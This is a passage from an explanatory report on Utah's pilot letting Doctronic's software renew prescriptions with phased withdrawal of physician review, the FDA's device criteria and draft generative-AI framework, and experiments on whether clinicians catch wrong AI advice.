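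Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. The software must also hand over a case if it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication or more complexity than a preset limit allows. The agreement does not give the preset limits. Medical Economics (2026) lists worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions among the triggers for a handover. Patients must see a clinician after a certain number of renewals, which varies by drug.

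The agreement covers 192 drugs, including vitamins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and the blood thinner apixaban. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It is doubtful that the list excludes all drugs that need such monitoring, because the office proposed in the same memo to require current laboratory results before Doctronic renews apixaban. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and adding checks for steroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

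Whether an apixaban dose is still right can depend on laboratory results. Suppose an 81-year-old takes 5 mg twice a day for an irregular heartbeat, and a recent blood test shows that their creatinine has risen above 1.5 mg/dL. Because of their age and kidney function, the recommended dose is now half that. The pharmacy record still shows 5 mg, and the patient may not know the test result or understand its importance.

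A doctor with the patient's full medical record could catch this, but Doctronic does not have to obtain it. The office considered requiring the record but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why. It argued that many ordinary renewals involve no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The point that human review is often minimal is reasonable, although the office had little data on it. The office also conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

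### From every case to a sample

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the software handed over |

To move past Phase One, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety as well as reach 250 patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but does not set a threshold for passing. Doctronic must also measure the share of eligible requests that the software approves, which could encourage the company to make the software less cautious.

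It is also unclear how the state counts cases. In the agreement, the thresholds of 250 and 1,000 are numbers of patients, but Nonalgorithmic reports that they apply to requests within each group of medicines. The agreement divides its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, a doctor would have to approve 2,250 requests in advance before every class could leave Phase One.

### Results so far

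In the first results the state released, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*). The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

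At those rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and physicians would want more information before approving about 65 of them. Physicians can ask for that information in Phase One. In Phase Three, the software would send all 720 renewals to the pharmacy, and a physician would later see only a few of the 65.

Doctronic supplies the data for these figures, and the physicians judged each case from the information the software had gathered. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. The officials also said that an independent evaluation had begun and that one drug had been removed from the list.

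The Department of Commerce had said that the software's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). This is probably the 99.2% in Doctronic's proposal to the state, which comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study, which compared treatment plans for new complaints and so is weak evidence about renewing drugs for chronic disease.

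The most recent figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%, according to Nonalgorithmic. That is far below the 72% in the first release. Patients may have abandoned some requests, or the two figures may measure different things. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

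About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Complaints to the office were about customer support. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also noted that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

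The pilot was still in Phase One then, and the state does not appear to have announced a later phase since. If it has not, the published results describe software under full physician review and provide little evidence of how safe it would be without that review.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service launched. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may otherwise stay on outdated or ineffective treatment for months or years.

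The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it relies on a safeguard that the pilot is meant to reduce. Pavelle gave Axios a similar defence, citing physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase and "continued physician involvement throughout".

Other groups supported the board. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals are not low-risk administrative work, because a patient's condition or other medicines may have changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

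The state agreed with critics on one point, Doctronic's limits on its own liability. The company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and generally capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The later slides list changes to the terms "to clarify liability".

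### State licences and federal devices

States decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. A doctor who renews a prescription needs a state licence but no FDA clearance. Software that does the same job may need permission from both the state and the FDA, and Utah can waive only its own requirements.

In Phase One, Doctronic could argue that its software qualifies for the decision support exclusion because it makes a recommendation to a physician, who can examine the patient's answers before deciding. That argument fails for the same software in Phase Two, when renewals take effect before any clinician reviews them. The software then no longer supports a clinician's decision, which Criterion 3 requires, and a later review cannot satisfy Criterion 4.

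Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks" and suggests they deserve lighter regulation. Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a medical device, but that exclusion is a poor fit for a program that asks about side effects and decides whether treatment should continue. Utah's AI office wrote in its memo that Doctronic was "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure" for doctors.

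The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, and that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions. The FDA's signal gives Doctronic less protection than a published enforcement policy would. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that the agency had not cleared any autonomous AI prescribing service.

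### H.R. 238 and the state bills

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change federal law to let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, provided that both the state and the FDA have authorised it. Utah's pilot would not meet that condition, because Doctronic has a state waiver but no FDA authorisation. LaRocco and colleagues object that the bill would grant AI complete autonomy. How much autonomy the AI had would depend largely on what the FDA required before authorising it, since the agency could require the software to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

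Some groups want states to go further than temporary waivers. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model policy, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of health care provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares this approach to the way nurse practitioners and physician assistants entered medicine through supervised practice. It would also require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting what AI may do, which might make it hard for regulators to respond to problems they discover. Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have programmes for testing products under relaxed rules, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) suggests similar disputes could arise there.

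In October 2026, Utah announced that it had approved three more pilots, which cover prescription refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes beyond Doctronic's agreement, which allows only renewals. All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). This time, outside evaluators are involved from the start (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

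On 24 November the AI office published a draft law that defines "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it, and be able to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, nor would review by a clinician who had too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the case.

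By this definition, only Phase One of Doctronic's pilot involves meaningful review. The draft would still allow the later phases, but only under a state agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls software that acts before clinician review, including the developer, could face malpractice claims like any health care provider.

The draft is stricter than Criterion 4 because it covers how a hospital uses the software. If a hospital gave one doctor 500 well-explained recommendations an hour, the doctor's approval would not count as review.

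### What prescribers think

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Few supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is close to what Doctronic does. It fell to 14% for complex patients, and to 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk refills.

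The survey then described software that stops and calls a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this feature. The low support for unsupervised prescribing suggests that many of them would not permit AI to prescribe even with the feature.

Clinicians also cared whether the confidence score was calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. For example, about 90 of 100 decisions reported with 90% confidence should be correct. On a five-point scale where 3 meant as safe as software that never calls a clinician, respondents rated calibrated software 3.71 and uncalibrated software 2.06. They apparently thought a misleading safeguard was worse than none. Doctronic's agreement requires handovers for clinical warning signs but not a calibrated confidence score.

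Clinicians wanted different information depending on why the software was unsure. When several drugs were reasonable and the evidence did not favour one, 71% wanted a summary of the options. When the patient was unlike most people in the training data, only 36.9% wanted that summary, and 46.9% preferred to see the patient's data with no recommendation. Leaving out the recommendation makes sense if a weak one would bias the doctor who has to correct it.

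The researchers also gave respondents four scenarios in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that AI had prescribed, and asked them to rate the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In every scenario, the average ratings were higher for the AI company, the regulator and the health system than for the clinician and the patient. The gap was narrowest when the software had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed.

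LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the software shows its uncertainty, but the study's design does not quite establish this. In the scenarios where the software showed its confidence, a clinician also reviewed and approved the prescription, and that alone could explain why respondents blamed the clinician more. Most respondents also came from one university hospital system, so other clinicians may feel differently.

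Liability was the main concern in the written comments, and a Brown University experiment suggests that clinicians have some reason to worry. In the experiment, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. According to Nonalgorithmic, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 72.9% when AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who overrules the software may therefore face more blame if the software turns out to be right.

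LaRocco and colleagues found only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, an algorithm called daGOAT used laboratory data to prescribe an immune-suppressing drug to transplant patients. The drug was meant to prevent severe graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. Physicians could veto the prescriptions. If prescriptions went ahead by default, this would not qualify as meaningful review under Utah's draft law. The trial also provides little evidence about Doctronic, which relies mostly on patients' answers and pharmacy records.

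### Whether staged withdrawal is a better test

Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with its software, which Criterion 4 does not require. Physicians wanted more information before approving 9% of the renewals the software recommended. This figure helps the state judge whether to let the software act alone.

But agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of safety. A physician who sees only what the software gathered will probably miss the 81-year-old's new kidney result too, and the state would record the mistake as agreement. The physician may also defer to the software's recommendation.

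The pilot is also too small to detect rare mistakes reliably. If the software makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 500, there is a 61% chance that none would occur in the first 250 renewals and an 8% chance that none would occur in the first 1,250. At 1,000 renewals a month in Phase Three, the software would make about two of these errors a month, but physicians who checked 5–10% of renewals would come across one only every five to ten months.

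IDx-DR was tested more rigorously, with accuracy thresholds set in advance and expert graders who did not know the software's results. Utah could test renewals in a similar way by giving independent physicians the full medical record and having them decide before seeing the software's recommendation. It could also set a maximum rate of dangerous errors and require enough cases to show that the software's rate was below that limit.

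Withdrawing clinician review in stages is therefore a better test of readiness than a rule based on intended review, but a weaker one than a trial with a pass mark and an independent standard. A regulator could use both staged withdrawal and a trial. In one of the long-term models in Utah's slides, the FDA evaluates an AI system's training before the state monitors the system through a "digital residency". Under this model, Doctronic would have had to pass a federal evaluation before handling any refill requests in Utah. The FDA has itself considered a similar approach, in which it would assess AI like a trainee doctor.

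## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Criterion 4 and the first phase of Utah's pilot both rely on clinicians noticing when software is wrong. Agreement rates like Doctronic's cannot show whether they do. Researchers test this with cases whose correct answers are known. Some insert errors into the advice, while others use the software's own mistakes.

### Whether review catches errors

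*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians saw error-free recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

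Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the drop on the three where the advice differed was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

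*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from AI advice among 70 US physicians. A customised GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its reasoning with the doctor's and criticised both. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% if they consulted the AI after writing down their own answers, and 85% if they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored about 87%, which was not significantly different from either group with AI.

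Everett and colleagues recorded what happened when doctors revised their own answers after seeing an AI's opinion. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. All but one of the falls were by a single point on a four-point scale. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the study provides little evidence of how often doctors catch them.

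Wrong AI advice can lead clinicians to make worse decisions than they would with no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states to decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in each of several patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with predictions from a machine-learning model. With a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong, they made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI. They gave more unnecessary treatment and left out more needed treatment.

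Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for Criterion 4, because the same explanation could be enough for one kind of clinician but not for another.

Clinicians can also miss an error because they don't know the right answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions on their own. They then saw answers from CORA, a language-model tool that cites guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

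When a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%). The paper's counts imply another 44 decisions in which the physician's initial answer and CORA's were both wrong, and none of those physicians ended up with the right answer. Physicians therefore made the correct final decision in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong (31 of 92).

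A trial of lung pathology software also found that the software and the pathologists were often wrong on the same cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of them. The pathologists therefore caught few of the software's mistakes, but in 81 of those 93 readings they had also been wrong without it. The other 12 went from right to wrong, compared with 477 readings in the trial that went from wrong to right, so the software did far more good than harm.

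Other experiments found more harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice. Still, the radiologists could have checked every suggestion against the mammogram.

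Doctors also miss errors in more routine work. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

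### Whether explanations help

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians in the study became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. This was an early warning for Criterion 4, but the explanations were images, whereas language models can give explanations in words and cite sources.

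In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other radiologists saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

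Step-by-step reasoning worked best. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% versus 75% of cases), but radiologists who saw this format were still more accurate after a statistical adjustment for that difference.

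Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their data on wrong diagnoses do not support this very well:

| What the radiologist saw | Gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
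| Ranked list of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little explanation. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mostly by leading them to accept more correct diagnoses.

The result for lists is the opposite of what the FDA expected when it preferred lists to single answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format. Some of those cases may have been so hard that radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without advice. The comparison is still more direct evidence on medical advice than the aeronautics paper the FDA had relied on.

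Citations also have mixed effects. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they switched to the correct answer in 77% of decisions where they judged at least one citation supportive, but in only 34% where they judged none supportive.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a citation and to change their answer.

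The physicians in this study had to read and rate every source before making a final decision, probably more review than most doctors do on a busy day. Their usual mistake was to accept a passage that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. The trial cited for nitrofurantoin in late pregnancy could mislead a doctor in the same way.

Chanda and colleagues cite two earlier findings consistent with this one. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the software, made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In another study, people without medical expertise trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations, even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

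Asking a model for more reasoning may not help clinicians catch its wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of that benefit disappeared when the lists were biased, and asking the model for further analysis did not restore it.

A developer could instead hide advice that is likely to be wrong. In their 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues replaced such predictions with the message "the model defers to you" for about half of the clinicians. Clinicians' accuracy was 55% when they saw this message, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, and 62% when they worked without AI. With the message, unnecessary treatment returned to its level without AI, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared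 with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

The researchers in this experiment used the correct diagnoses to determine which predictions the software would hide. A real product would have to select them without knowing the diagnoses, and would presumably do worse. This is a problem for a safeguard that many prescribers wanted in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues: having software hand uncertain cases to a clinician. The handover can also influence what the clinician does next.

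### Whether time pressure makes it worse

None of these experiments compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones, so they cannot measure the effect of time pressure. But they show that clinicians follow wrong advice even when they have time to think. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had no time limit.

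This weakens the FDA's distinction between urgent and non-urgent decisions. The FDA may well be right that doctors cannot review advice during an emergency, but having more time does not ensure that they will review it well.

Some indirect evidence suggests that clinicians with less time would catch less wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor with one minute can verify less than a doctor with ten. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested conditions closer to a working clinic, with suggestions arriving while the physician was still questioning the patient, and also found signs of over-reliance. A proper test would give clinicians the same cases and the same wrong advice, and randomly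 assign them one minute or ten.

### What clinicians do in practice

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override software, but they rarely know how often those overrides were correct. One older study measured this for automated electrocardiogram readings. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

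Clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong electrocardiogram readings, a much better result than in most of the experiments. Perhaps they knew that these machines often make this mistake, and they could look at the trace themselves. Although clinician review worked fairly well here, it cannot exempt software that reads electrocardiograms from regulation, because such software fails Criterion 1.

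Clinicians can also ignore much of an AI's output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts of replies to patients, and found a utilisation rate of 19.4%. This rate does not show how often they caught errors, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including many that nobody answered, and a doctor may discard an accurate draft because of its tone.

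*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps refer patients from primary care to specialists. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. It barely could, which suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, and a doctor can accept one wrong suggestion without changing how the notes look overall.

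In another trial in ordinary primary care, an AI support tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The two trials suggest that clinicians can use such tools safely on average, but they do not show what happens to patients when the tool is wrong.

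### When review makes accurate software worse

Review has a cost as well as a benefit, because a clinician who can correct bad advice can also reject good advice. A simple model shows when the benefit is larger. Suppose software gives wrong advice at rate *e*. Clinicians catch a share *c* of those errors and make the right decision instead. They also spoil a share *w* of the correct advice, by rejecting it and making a wrong decision. The final error rate is then:

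*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the errors clinicians miss, and the second is the errors they add. Suppose clinicians catch half of the errors (*c* = 50%) and spoil 3% of the correct advice (*w* = 3%). If the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, clinicians fix 50 of those but spoil 27 of the 900 correct recommendations. That leaves 77 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 7.7%.

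If the software is wrong in only 40 of 1,000 cases, the same clinicians correct 20 of those errors but introduce about 29 in the other 960 cases, so review raises the error rate from 4% to about 4.9%.

Review helps if clinicians fix more errors than they add, which means that *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Rearranging this gives the break-even point:

*e* = *w* / (*c* + *w*)

With these illustrative numbers, the software's break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. Below that rate, review adds more errors than it removes. If clinicians caught every mistake but still changed 3% of the correct advice to wrong advice, the break-even rate would be about 2.9%.

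The study by Chanda and colleagues makes it possible to put real numbers into the model. Its published counts imply the following results for the 736 decisions:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA's error rate was 12.5%. Physicians caught 34% of its errors but gave a wrong final answer on 10.4% of the questions it got right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer. Their final error rate was 17.4%, so CORA alone would have done better on these questions than physicians using it. At those rates, physician review would reduce errors only if CORA's error rate were above about 24%.

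But physicians working without CORA were wrong 29.2% of the time. Using the software therefore greatly reduced physicians' errors, even though physician review did not greatly reduce the software's errors. The first comparison matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy an assistive tool, and the second to a regulator deciding whether clinician review makes the tool safer.

Other research suggests that clinicians fail to use much of the good advice AI gives them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans. An AI system raised their scores by about 13 points out of 100, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who gained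 nothing on average from a model that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

These results don't justify removing the clinician. Most of the studies used written cases with the relevant facts already chosen, whereas a doctor seeing a real patient may notice that the record is wrong or that the patient looks much sicker than the data suggest. In the model, *c* and *w* also stay fixed when the software improves. Clinicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, which would lower *c*, but they may also reject good advice less often, which would lower *w*.

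The model also gives all errors equal weight. If the errors that clinicians catch are five times as harmful as the ones they add, the break-even point in the illustration falls from 5.7% to about 1.2%. Review could then be worthwhile for software that is right 98% of the time, even though the review would increase the total number of mistakes.

### What this means for Criterion 4

The experiments tested only a small part of the information that the FDA recommends developers disclose. None tested whether a description of the training data, the results of validation studies or a warning about missing patient information helps clinicians reject wrong advice. Such disclosures might help, but this is currently only a plausible assumption.

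There is better evidence for step-by-step reasoning and citations, but it mainly shows that they help clinicians accept correct advice. Neither has reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Most promisingly, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they could see that the citations did not support it. The researchers propose tests of tools that warn the doctor when a search has found only weak evidence, show whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer.

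People defer more when advice is hard to verify, so a display that makes checking easy is also worth testing. For example, it could show a patient's details beside the dosing thresholds for apixaban.

The FDA has not specified a usability test, so developers have to design their own. Measuring *c* and *w* directly would be a better test than asking clinicians whether they understand the explanation, since most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation thought the drafts were safe while missing errors in them.

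The developer would recruit clinicians who are meant to use the product, including those with the least training, and give them realistic cases with known answers. Some of the advice would contain errors the product is likely to make, such as citing a real study of different patients or omitting a warning. The developer would randomly assign clinicians to work without advice, with the advice only, or with the advice and its explanation. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the explanation helps, and comparing them with the first would show whether clinicians do worse with wrong advice than with none. The developer should record final decisions, how harmful any mistakes would be, and how long each review takes.

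To measure a catch rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, such a test would need roughly 96 decisions on wrong advice, and more if each clinician contributed several. If the product is wrong 5% of the time, 96 errors would require about 1,920 recommendations, or 48 for each of 40 clinicians. The developer could save time by planting more errors, but clinicians who saw a mistake in every third case would soon become more suspicious than they would be at work. Repeating the test after several months of ordinary use would also be worthwhile.

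## The FDA's 2026 proposal to grade software by how independently it acts

Under current law, a software function either is or is not a device, which may depend on whether a clinician can review its advice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, suggests a more gradual approach that would grade generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

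Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's definition of generative AI, which covers models that imitate their training data to produce new text, images, audio or other content. Such models are difficult to test in the usual way. IDx had to test its software on one disease and one camera, with three possible outputs, whereas a device built on a language model may accept almost any question, answer the same question in different ways, and behave differently after another company updates the underlying model.

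### The two axes

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four positions on the activity axis. At the lowest, software gives non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. At the second, it directs someone to act, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision by assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders. At the highest, it takes such actions fully autonomously.

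The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, depending on the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risks. The more independently software acts, the less oversight it gets, so its mistakes are more likely to reach a patient. Supervision makes this less likely only if supervisors catch the mistakes, and in experiments clinicians often did not.

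Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples, which show why the agency wants both axes:

| Example | Activity | Possible harm | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Limited | The rash is usually minor and the treatment mild |
| Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Information that directs action | Severe | A person having a heart attack might stay at home |
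| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Action | Lower | The diagnosis is already certain, and most mistakes would be treatable |
| Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke | Action | Severe | The drugs can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient |

Software that only gives advice about chest pain may therefore pose more risk than software that prescribes antibiotics by itself.

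The user also matters, because the same output may carry more risk for a patient than for a clinician, or for a generalist than for a specialist, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This could affect OpenEvidence, since many of its users ask about fields other than their own. The FDA is also considering a higher position for software that measures something or processes a signal, because users often cannot verify the result.

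Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The FDA would also count unnecessary referrals as harm, so a company could not make its software look safe by sending everyone to an emergency department.

### Where existing products would fit

Doctronic's software would count as acting under supervision in the first phase of Utah's pilot and as fully autonomous for most patients in the third. The second phase is harder to classify because the checks happen after the fact. The possible harm depends on the drug, since a mistaken vitamin renewal is much less serious than the wrong dose of apixaban.

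OpenEvidence gives non-directive information when it summarises trials, but directs action when it recommends one antibiotic. The FDA would assess how a realistic conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general information can become more directive. But if the product meets the four existing criteria, it is not a device and the grid does not apply.

IDx-DR does not use generative AI, so the discussion paper does not cover it, but the same reasoning would make its diagnosis an autonomous action. The harm from one wrong result is usually moderate, because the disease progresses slowly.

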